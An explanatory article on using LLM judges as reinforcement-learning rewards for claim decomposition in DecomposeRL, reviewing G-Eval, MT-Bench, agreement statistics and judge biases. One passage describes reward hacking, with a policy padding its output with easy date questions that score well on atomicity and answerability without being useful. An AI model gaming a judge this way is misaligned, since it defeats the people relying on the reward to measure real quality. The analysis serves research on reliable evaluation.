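# LLM judges as reward components for atomicity, answerability and coverage

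## LLM judges, rewards and the three criteria

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a document supports or refutes a statement, such as the statement that the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Some systems return only a verdict. Others first split the claim into smaller questions, a step called decomposition, then answer each question from the document and work out the verdict from the answers. This lets a reader see where the claim went wrong. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a language model to decompose claims by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a claim several times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Much of the reward comes from a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, which grades the first model's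 questions and answers.

For the claim about the Nobel Prize, the trained system, DecomposeRL, produced three questions:

1. Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*?
2. Who wrote *Animal Farm*?
3. Did the author win the Nobel Prize in Literature?

The document was a short web text on George Orwell, with the dates of both books, two posthumous awards and a statement that he never received a Nobel Prize. Together, the answers refute the claim.

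### Atomicity, answerability and coverage

A question is atomic if it asks about exactly one thing. "Who wrote *Animal Farm*, and did that person win a Nobel Prize?" is not atomic because it asks for two facts, and an answer that gets only one of them right can't be marked simply as correct or incorrect.

A question is answerable only if the document contains everything that a full answer needs. "Did the Nobel committee ever shortlist Orwell?" is atomic, and a historian might know the answer, but it is not answerable here because the web text doesn't contain the answer. *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of machine-written questions, uses nearly the same definition.

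Coverage is a property of the whole set of questions. If the third question were "In what year did *Animal Farm* appear?", it would be atomic and the document would answer it (1945), but none of the three answers would cover the prize, so the claim would remain undecided. DecomposeRL measures coverage by giving a judge the claim and the answers, without the document, and checking whether it reaches the right verdict.

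The criteria conflict slightly. The safest way to write atomic, answerable questions is to ask about easy things that the document plainly contains. Only the coverage reward encourages the system to ask about the part of the claim that matters.

### Why rules and word overlap fall short

The obvious rule for atomicity, forbidding "and", can flag harmless wording and miss a second fact. While preparing their training data, Roy Dipta and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write sample questions, one of which asks whether *Get Low* is a song by "Lil Jon & the East Side Boyz (featuring the Ying Yang Twins)". The ampersand is part of the band's name, and the words in brackets add a second fact without a conjunction.

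Keywords are also a poor test of answerability. The Orwell text mentions a retrospective Hugo Award for *Animal Farm* and gives its year. "When did *Animal Farm* win its Hugo?" can therefore be answered from the text, but "Which books did *Animal Farm* beat to its Hugo?" cannot, though both questions share their main words with it. The words a question needs can also depend on the document. The third question above uses only "the author", which works because the text is about one writer. A rule for coverage would have to infer a verdict from a handful of free-text answers, which is the verification task itself.

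Researchers who generate questions automatically long relied on metrics of word overlap, which compare a new text with a reference written in advance. BLEU takes the share of the new text's word sequences that also occur in the reference, averages over sequences of different lengths, and lowers the score if the new text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order. *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (Nema and Khapra, 2018) gives an example of how such scores can mislead, using the reference "Who was the director of Titanic?" The fragment "director of Titanic?" gets a BLEU score of 36.8 out of 100, while "Who was the director of?", which nobody could answer, gets 81.9. Every word sequence in both fragments occurs in the reference, so their scores differ only because of the brevity penalty,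 e^(1 − r/c) for a reference of r words and a candidate of c words. Five words out of six give e^(−0.2), or 0.819, and three out of six give e^(−1), or 0.368. The penalty depends only on length, so it is the same whether the missing word is "Titanic" or "the".

They then damaged questions from three datasets by deleting or swapping words, and asked people to rate how much of the necessary information was left. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, BLEU-4 correlated with the ratings at 0.065 and ROUGE-L at 0.165, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Two human raters correlated with each other at 0.82. The raters never saw the source document, so the study measures whether a question is complete in itself. In *QGEval* the raters did have the passage, but over 3,000 questions the correlations with answerability were still only 0.080 for BLEU-4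 and 0.127 for ROUGE-L. These may be low partly because nearly every question was good, with an average rating of 2.79 out of 3, which left little variation for a metric to track. *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* (2023) reports a clearer failure, in which BLEU and ROUGE gave their lowest scores to the system whose questions were the most answerable.

### Judges, and how researchers check them

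A language model judge needs no reference text, and its instructions can state the criterion in ordinary words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the MT-Bench set of chat questions, makes this case for open-ended answers, for which it considers hand-written rules and overlap metrics inadequate. It also describes the main judging formats. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, which the paper calls single answer grading, the model scores one answer alone.

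Pairwise comparison of eight texts takes 28 judgments, while pointwise scoring takes eight, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Pointwise scores can miss fine differences and may shift when the judge model changes. DecomposeRL's judge works pointwise. For answerability, it reads the document and one question and returns 1 or 0, with instructions to return 0 if the document only partly answers the question. For atomicity, it works through five yes-or-no checks.

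To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers usually compare its verdicts with people's. Agreement is the share of cases in which the two give the same verdict, and the best-known figure in the field, over 80% between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench, is of this kind. A raw percentage can flatter a judge, though, because two judges will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

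$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, which is what one would expect if each judge kept its usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose a person and a model each mark 90 of 100 questions as answerable. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. If each had marked 50 questions as answerable instead, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

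This matters for the criteria here, since a competent model's questions mostly *are* answerable and the interesting cases are the rare failures. Real examples go the same way. A judge in one study that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had kappas just below zero on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, even though raw agreement was high. (Kappa is harsh in such cases. A few disputed items can sink it.)

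Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it, because their own estimate of one third for chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties are the more likely explanation for the rest, since the 85% excludes them and the kappa appears to include them.

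When the verdicts are scores, the usual measure is rank correlation, which ranges from −1 if two sets of scores put the texts in opposite orders to 1 if the orders are identical. If people rank four questions A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the judge orders five of the six pairs as people do and reverses one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, which is based on the difference between each question's two ranks, is 0.8. Neither measure changes if a judge scores every text two points too high.

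### How a score trains a model

DecomposeRL trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy (the model in training) writes a group of complete outputs, or rollouts. DecomposeRL uses eight. Each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

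$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update then makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

With rewards of 3, 4, 4 and 5, the mean is 4 and the differences from it are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squared differences average 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. This follows the formula in Bay and Yearick's *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would change the nonzero advantages to ±1.22. The policy moves towards the output that scored 5 and away from the one that scored 3, and the two that scored 4 have no effect.

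If all four rewards are 4, every difference is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. The same happens whenever all four rewards are equal. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, 44% of groups on a large set of mathematics problems would have identical rewards.

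Under this formula, a judge that overrates every attempt by the same amount does no harm, since rewards of 5, 6, 6 and 7 give the same advantages as 3, 4, 4 and 5. A judge that gives nearly the same score to everything is a problem. Roy Dipta and colleagues first tried asking their judge how relevant each question was to the claim, and it gave about 0.9 to almost every question, including those only loosely connected to the claim. Most of such a reward cancels out, and the small differences that remain may do more harm because normalization magnifies them. Rewards of 4, 4, 4 and 4.1 produce advantages of −0.58 three times and 1.73 once, so a quirk worth a tenth of a point pushes the policy harder than the two-point spread did in the first example. The effect is milder in DecomposeRL, which adds seven rewards together before normalizing, so the spread of the others can outweigh a small quirk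 in one. GRPO therefore depends on whether a judge can correctly rank several attempts by the same model at the same claim, which tend to be similar. High agreement averaged over many prompts and many different systems can be weak evidence of that ability.

### From evaluation to reward

DecomposeRL relies on a strong LLM judge to reward atomicity, answerability and coverage. In its appendix, under the heading "LLM-as-judge in the loop", Roy Dipta and colleagues justify this by citing earlier research that "validates LLMs as cheap evaluators of text quality", including the MT-Bench paper and G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring generated text with GPT-4. This raises the question of whether a judge's agreement with people on one task justifies using it as a reward on another.

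The conditions in these studies differ considerably from those in DecomposeRL. The MT-Bench paper's main result is about GPT-4, while DecomposeRL's judge is Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model with open weights. The MT-Bench paper used chat answers and the other study mainly summaries, while DecomposeRL's judge scores short questions about a claim. Both studies also scored existing texts that nobody had written to get a high score from the judge, whereas GRPO repeatedly updates the policy towards outputs that the judge scores higher.

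That last difference makes reward hacking possible, where a policy raises the measured reward without improving the quality it stands for, or while harming it. With the Orwell claim, a policy might learn that questions about publication dates always pass as atomic and answerable, and pad its output with them. Its average on those two criteria would rise while the questions became less useful. The judge could be right about every question, so testing its accuracy question by question would not reveal the problem. DecomposeRL also rewards coverage and keeping the number of questions close to a target, which should keep this trick from increasing the total reward. As a safeguard, *DeepSeekMath* penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started from, but Roy Dipta and colleagues set that penalty to zero. Directly after the sentence that justifies the judge,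 they write that reward models built on LLM judges "can be exploited via reward hacking under heavy optimization pressure".

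## G-Eval: scoring summaries one criterion at a time

MT-Bench and G-Eval are the best-known studies that DecomposeRL cites in support of its judge, and G-Eval is the closer precedent. An MT-Bench judge assesses the overall quality of a chat answer. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a model rate a text on one criterion, such as coherence, with a separate prompt for each criterion. DecomposeRL's judge also assesses one criterion at a time. The original study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but researchers were still using its prompt format with newer models in November 2026.

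### From a criterion to a score

A G-Eval prompt opens with a task introduction instructing the model to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. The criterion and its scale follow. Coherence, for example, is rated from 1 to 5, and a coherent summary is defined as one that builds from sentence to sentence instead of being "a heap of related information". The next part is a list of evaluation steps, which Liu and colleagues have the model write by giving it the introduction, the criterion and the heading "Evaluation Steps" and letting it continue. The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a form with a single blank for the score.

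Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, a term that usually refers to reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In G-Eval, the model writes the steps once per criterion and reuses them for every summary. Because the form is limited to "scores ONLY", the model writes no reasoning about the particular summary. The steps it writes for one criterion can also include part of another. One of the three steps for coherence is to check whether the summary covers the article's key points, which sounds more like relevance.

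The model could simply write a number in the blank, but Liu and colleagues saw two faults in this. On some tasks one number dominates, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate well with people's. Models also tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model assigns to it:

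$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a model gives summary A a 2 with probability 0.3, a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.1. Summary A's score is the weighted average, 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.8. If summary B gets a 2 with probability 0.1, a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.3, it scores 3.2. The most likely rating is 3 for both, so they would probably have tied if the model had just given each summary one rating.

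GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores for each summary at temperature 1, where the model produces each score about as often as its probabilities imply. Six 2s, twelve 3s and two 4s would again give 2.8. But the estimate is noisy. With probabilities as spread out as these, the standard error of a 20-sample average is about 0.13. If the true scores of two summaries differ by only 0.1, the summary with the higher true score will get an equal or lower sampled average about a third of the time.

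The G-Eval paper's example is a summary of a football story that received a coherence score of 2.59. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reproduces what is probably the same summary, along with three experts' ratings. The summary names the wrong man as the substitute and ends with leftover website text about Arsenal news. The experts rated its coherence 2, 1 and 1.

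### Results on three benchmarks

The main test was SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. People rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- coherence, as above
- consistency, meaning that the article supports every statement
- fluency, meaning that the individual sentences are well formed
- relevance, meaning that the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest

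The table gives Spearman correlations with those ratings. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words with a reference summary. UniEval uses a much smaller language model, T5, to answer one yes-or-no question per criterion.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
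| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

The published mean of 0.514, which later papers often quote, does not match the four figures beside it, which average 0.536. The GPT-3.5 row has a smaller mismatch, while the means for ROUGE-1 and UniEval match their figures. G-Eval with GPT-4 leads whichever mean is used, though it barely beats UniEval on coherence, and its largest lead is on relevance. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval scores below UniEval on all four criteria, so the prompt format alone did not produce GPT-4's lead.

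Liu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the evaluation steps, GPT-4's correlations fell by between 0.009 (relevance) and 0.023 (fluency). Without the probability weighting, they fell by 0.036 on relevance and by almost nothing on fluency. Asking only for a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with no task introduction, definition or steps, lowered the correlations by between 0.059 and 0.086. Telling the judge what the criterion means therefore seems to have mattered more than either the steps or the weighting. The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its published mean from 0.346 to 0.401.

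GPT-4 had a higher Kendall's tau without the weighting (0.446 against 0.418). Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which tau counts as neither right nor wrong. If people rank four texts from worst to best, a judge that gives the lower two a 3 and the upper two a 4 orders four pairs correctly and ties the other two. Its tau is 0.82 in the common variant that adjusts for ties. If it then breaks one tie correctly and the other incorrectly, tau falls to 0.67. A coarse judge can thus get a higher tau than a finer one by giving the same score to texts that are hard to rank.

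Topical-Chat tests replies in conversations that draw on a supplied fact, with ratings for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. G-Eval's mean Spearman correlation there was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, against 0.417 for UniEval. The GPT-4 version's lead was smaller by Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, at 0.575 against UniEval's 0.552.

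QAGS covers only factual consistency, in summaries from two news datasets. For this test, Liu and colleagues replaced the five-point scale with a question about whether the summary contained a factual inconsistency. GPT-4 achieved an average Spearman correlation of 0.611, compared with 0.575 for UniEval and 0.461 for GPT-3.5. This suggests that checking a text against its source takes a stronger model than judging conversation does.

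### What a correlation near 0.5 allows

If there are no ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.418 means that the judge orders about 71% of pairs of texts as people do, compared with 50% for random guessing. People's ratings do contain ties, so the 71% is approximate.

That is enough to compare systems over many texts if the judge's errors on different texts are independent. If the judge scores the better system's summary higher on only 60% of articles, that system will still win a majority of 100 articles about 97% of the time. But the judge's score is a poor basis for a decision about any single text. Suppose someone uses the judge to pick the best of eight texts, and both its scores and the true quality follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen text will exceed the average by about half as much as the best one does. Averaging over more texts will also not remove a consistent bias,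 such as overrating length or a familiar style.

SummEval results of this kind are usually "summary-level", meaning researchers compute the correlation across the 16 summaries of each article and then average over the articles. GRPO makes a similar comparison, between several outputs for the same prompt. But SummEval's summaries come from 16 different systems, and Haldar and colleagues found that the identity of the system explains up to 31% of the variance in experts' ratings on a criterion. A judge can therefore do fairly well on SummEval by telling good systems from bad ones, which it can't do with the eight rollouts in a DecomposeRL group because they all come from one policy.

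Part of the gap between 0.5 and 1 exists because the human raters disagree with each other. Haldar and colleagues compared each SummEval expert with the median of the other two, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree at chance level and negative when they disagree systematically. The average was 0.75 for consistency, 0.60 for coherence, 0.57 for fluency and 0.42 for relevance. No judge could match every expert on relevance, because the experts' ratings conflict.

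### Human summaries against GPT-3.5's

Liu and colleagues suspected that a language model might favour text written by language models. They used an existing dataset in which annotators had compared freelance writers' summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. They grouped the pairs by whether the annotators preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated the two equally good, and had GPT-4 score every summary.

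GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries. The gaps were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4. GPT-4's scores did partly reflect people's preferences, because it scored human summaries higher in the group where annotators preferred them than in the other groups.

The paper offers two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart, and the annotators in this dataset hardly agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.07). The second is that GPT-4 may judge summaries by the same standard that GPT-3.5 uses to write them. Unreliable human labels could explain why GPT-4's scores did not follow people's preferences, but not why they favoured GPT-3.5 in every group, since random noise would not consistently favour one side. The experiment cannot show whether the judge was biased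 or GPT-3.5's summaries were slightly better in a way that the annotators' verdicts did not capture.

Liu and colleagues warned that if such scores serve as a reward, models may reinforce their own habits and overfit to their own version of the criteria instead of the real one. They did not train a model to test this. DecomposeRL cites G-Eval as one of the papers validating LLM judges, although it uses them in the way Liu and colleagues explicitly warned about.

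*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) repeats the comparison between human and machine summaries with five newer models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families. For all five models, human raters and an LLM judge both gave human-written and model-written summaries significantly different scores on informativeness and faithfulness. But on coherence, the human raters' scores differed significantly for four models and the judge's for two, and Claude was the only model for which both differed.

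### Re-tests with newer models

A newer model is not always a better judge. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ran G-Eval's original prompts once on each of 12 models, at temperature 0 and without probability weighting. On SummEval, GPT-4 Turbo had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.51, close to what Liu and colleagues had reported for unweighted GPT-4. Its successor, GPT-4o, scored 0.32, below the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini at 0.45. Open models ranged from 0.18 for Mistral-Small to 0.52 for Mistral-Large. Some of the low correlations may reflect ties, which probability weighting would have broken.

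A model that judges one criterion well may judge another poorly. In *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a Spearman correlation with people's ratings of 0.39 on relevance but only 0.20 on coherence. GPT-4.1-nano's correlations were 0.20 on relevance and 0.36 on coherence. Anyone who chose between the two models by validating them on coherence would have chosen the worse judge of relevance.

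Haldar and colleagues scored all of SummEval with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, open models of about 27 billion parameters, which makes them comparable in size to DecomposeRL's judge. They kept G-Eval's form and weighted sum, added a description of each of the five score levels, and rounded the result to a whole number. Agreement with the median expert, again as Krippendorff's alpha, varied enormously by criterion:

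| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.516 | 0.557 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.648 | 0.546 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.379 | −0.192 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.472 | 0.509 | 0.416 |

On relevance, both models exceed the expert benchmark, but their task is easier because a median of three ratings is steadier than a median of two. Both models fail on fluency. A judge that always answered 5 would have matched the median expert rating on 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 matched it on 13% and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, mostly because they scored too low. Haldar and colleagues suggest the scores were low because SummEval's summaries are all in lower case and the instructions tell the judge to look for formatting problems.

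The two models still ordered the summaries somewhat as the experts did. Before rounding, their fluency scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.25 and 0.30 with the experts' ratings, lower than on the other criteria. Scoring every summary too low by the same amount would do no harm under GRPO, but applying a pass mark to the same scores would reject most of the good summaries.

Prompting for one criterion at a time also doesn't guarantee that the judge separates the criteria as people do. In the experts' ratings, coherence correlated with relevance and consistency with fluency, while the other pairs had slightly negative correlations. SummEval's crowd workers came close to giving each summary a single overall grade on all four criteria. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept the criteria about as distinct as the experts did, but grouped them differently. Gemma 3's coherence and fluency scores correlated at 0.53,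 compared with −0.17 for the experts, so its coherence score evidently includes something that the experts don't count as coherence.

Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the experts' ratings from the models' internal activations just before the score. The probes agreed with the experts more than the reported scores did in seven of eight cases. On fluency, where the reported scores had negative agreement, the probes reached 0.56 for Gemma 3 and 0.60 for Qwen 3.5. The probes had the advantage of learning from expert ratings, but a probe trained the same way on the model's output alone did less well. At least some of the information about quality therefore seems to be lost when the model turns its assessment into a number.

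Average agreement also doesn't show where a judge is unreliable. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected SummEval ratings from 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's severity and the criterion, and measured how far each rating deviated from the prediction. Estimates of overall quality from the seven larger models and from the three experts had a Spearman correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of their deviations correlated at only 0.09, so the models and the experts mostly had trouble with different cases. Across all raters, consistency was the models' worst criterion, with 75% of summaries above their median deviation, compared with 51% for people. A person who spot-checks the cases that look difficult would miss many of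 those where the models' ratings are erratic.

The weighted score has its own technical weakness. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that software can read the probabilities of "1" to "5" even when the model is about to write something else. After G-Eval's coherence prompt, which ends in a colon with no space, the small model Qwen3-4B gave the five scores a combined probability of about 0.001%. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 still produces a normal-looking score. Adding a space to each option raised the total to 99%, but all five options then began with the same token, the space, so every summary got the same score on all seven models tested. Liu and colleagues' 20 samples from GPT-4 avoid the problem because they record what the model wrote. Researchers who read probabilities directly, as Haldar and colleagues did, need to check for it.

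SummEval's 16 systems predate modern language models and make more surface errors than current ones, so the differences between their summaries are probably easier to spot. Its ratings have also been public for years, so newer judges may have been trained on them. Bavaresco (2025) lists this kind of data leakage among the obstacles to general conclusions about LLM judges.

### Yes-or-no questions in place of ratings

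The difference between a coherence score of 3 and a score of 4 is vague, and different models apply different thresholds. Several methods therefore replace the rating with narrower questions. An early one, *DecompEval* (2023), has a model answer subquestions about a text, then adds the answers to the prompt and asks a final yes-or-no question. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

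Lee and colleagues replace the final judgment with the share of yes-or-no questions answered "yes". For each criterion, people choose the aspects that matter and write a few seed questions, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds variations and filters out redundant or irrelevant questions, which leaves about 25 per criterion. A text with 15 "yes" answers out of 20 scores 0.75. DecomposeRL's five atomicity checks follow the same general idea.

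The checklist raised GPT-4o's mean correlation on SummEval from 0.32 to 0.50 and Mistral-Small's from 0.18 to 0.45. Judges that had done well with G-Eval's prompts gained little; GPT-4 Turbo, for example, rose from 0.51 to 0.52. Agreement between the judges improved much more. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 across the 12 models, and from 0.05 to 0.67 among the three largest open models. The choice of judge therefore matters less with a checklist, though judges that agree can still share a mistake.

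People's scores change with the format too. When three annotators completed the checklist for 20 summaries, their results had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with SummEval's original ratings.

Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) automate the writing of the questions in *Ask, Don't Judge*. In their method, BinEval, a model turns the task description into explicit requirements, splits each into yes-or-no questions, and groups the questions by criterion. A judge answers each question independently, and the score for a criterion is again the share of "yes" answers. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, gives BinEval's mean Spearman correlation on SummEval as 0.563 with Claude as the judge. That is 0.049 above G-Eval's published mean, but only 0.027 above the mean calculated from G-Eval's four published correlations, and some of the difference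 may come from using Claude instead of GPT-4.

BinEval did better than G-Eval on coherence, consistency and fluency, but worse on relevance. Cho and colleagues used disagreements over individual questions to rewrite the judge's prompt. Corrections from human ratings raised the correlation on fluency by 0.119, and corrections from a stronger model raised it on consistency by 0.136, but neither helped with relevance. NotesByLex suggests that relevance is too broad a judgment to split into independent checks. A reader can verify one statement on its own, but has to compare the whole summary with the whole article to decide whether something important is missing. Relevance is the closest of SummEval's four criteria to coverage, and none of the four corresponds to atomicity or answerability.

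## MT-Bench: how often GPT-4 agreed with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, tests whether GPT-4 prefers the same chatbot answers as people do. Besides G-Eval, it is the best-known study behind DecomposeRL's judge. Its 2023 figure of over 80% agreement is still quoted, but it depends heavily on which comparisons are counted.

### Questions, answers and votes

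MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. In one example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Zheng and colleagues paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, about $35 an hour to compare pairs of answers. Each of these "experts", as the paper calls them, compared answers for at least 20 questions, which produced about 3,000 votes in total.

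A second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the about 30,000 votes the site collected in its first month.

### What the 85% counts

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. An answer won if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and Zheng and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time on the first-turn questions, and two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

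Two judges who guess at random agree half the time when there are two possible verdicts, and a third of the time when there are three. Putting these values into the formula for kappa gives:

| Comparison | Ties | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | left out | 85% | (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70 |
| Two experts | left out | 81% | (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.62 |
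| GPT-4 and an expert | included | 66% | (0.66 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.49 |
| Two experts | included | 63% | (0.63 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.45 |

These are approximations, because a true kappa would use each judge's actual mix of verdicts. Still, 0.49 is close to the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues report, which suggests that their kappa includes ties.

Leaving out ties raises agreement from 66% to 85% but cuts the number of votes from 1,343 to 859. These figures imply that GPT-4 and the expert agreed on only about a third of the 484 comparisons in which at least one of them called a tie. Two experts agreed with each other slightly less often on such comparisons. So neither people nor GPT-4 reliably recognized when two answers were equally good. Under GRPO, rewarding imagined differences between equally good answers would push the policy in arbitrary directions.

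Leaving out ties also favors judges that often fail to pick a winner. On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 83% when ties were left out. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 54%. GPT-3.5 had many more ties, often because its verdict changed with the order of the answers, and the calculation without ties drops those cases.

GPT-4 agreed with experts slightly more than they agreed with each other, but this is partly an effect of the calculation. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people and scores 2/3. Zheng and colleagues point this out themselves, and give the agreement between a single expert and the majority of experts as an upper limit for any judge. That limit is 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4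 is therefore 5 points short of it on one calculation and 15 points short on the other. (The limit is probably a bit too high, since each expert's own vote seems to count towards the majority.)

When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. The experts considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have contained something the experts had missed, or the experts may have been persuaded by fluent writing. The experiment had no comparison group that saw an equally fluent argument for the other answer, so we can't tell which.

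Judges' agreement with MT-Bench's experts has barely changed in three years, even though models have improved. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in spring 2026 and found agreement rates of 79% to 85%, excluding ties. The experts' disagreements with each other probably leave little room for improvement, so MT-Bench can no longer be used to distinguish good judges from very good ones.

The votes also record only which answer a person preferred. Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation that they merged several aspects of helpfulness, including accuracy, relevance and creativity, into a single preference. An expert who preferred an answer for its accuracy and one who preferred it for its writing cast the same vote. High agreement on such votes is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess one property, such as answerability, separately from the others.

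### Similar answers are harder to judge

Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement for each pair of models, excluding ties. It was about 70% for models that won about equally often and nearly 100% for models that were far apart. Corrected for chance, 70% agreement becomes 0.40. Many of the comparisons behind the 85% were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. The same judge would have agreed with people less often if the six models had been similar in strength.

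GRPO compares rollouts from a single policy, which puts it at the difficult end of this range, and a judge of rollouts rarely gets the easy comparisons that raised GPT-4's average. The 70% isn't a direct estimate of how well such a judge would do, though, because two attempts by one model can differ a lot. One may ask about the decisive part of a claim while the other misses it.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests this more directly. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Three answers came from the same Llama model, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5's scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, and at 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where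 all four answers were good or all four were bad.

GRPO does the same subtraction when it removes the group's mean reward, so only the weaker correlation is useful for training. Landesberg tested how well GPT-5's scores could be used to pick the best of the four answers, but did not train a model. 32% of the picks were correct, compared with about 25% for random choice, and using the scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random choice.

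One cause was that GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. When it compared two answers directly instead, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the pairs were deliberately easy. Where the pointwise scores had tied, GPT-5's direct comparisons were right 66% of the time on the smallest differences in quality and 94% on the largest. GPT-4 showed much the same pattern in 2023. DecomposeRL scores answerability as either 1 or 0, which leaves even less room to express a small difference.

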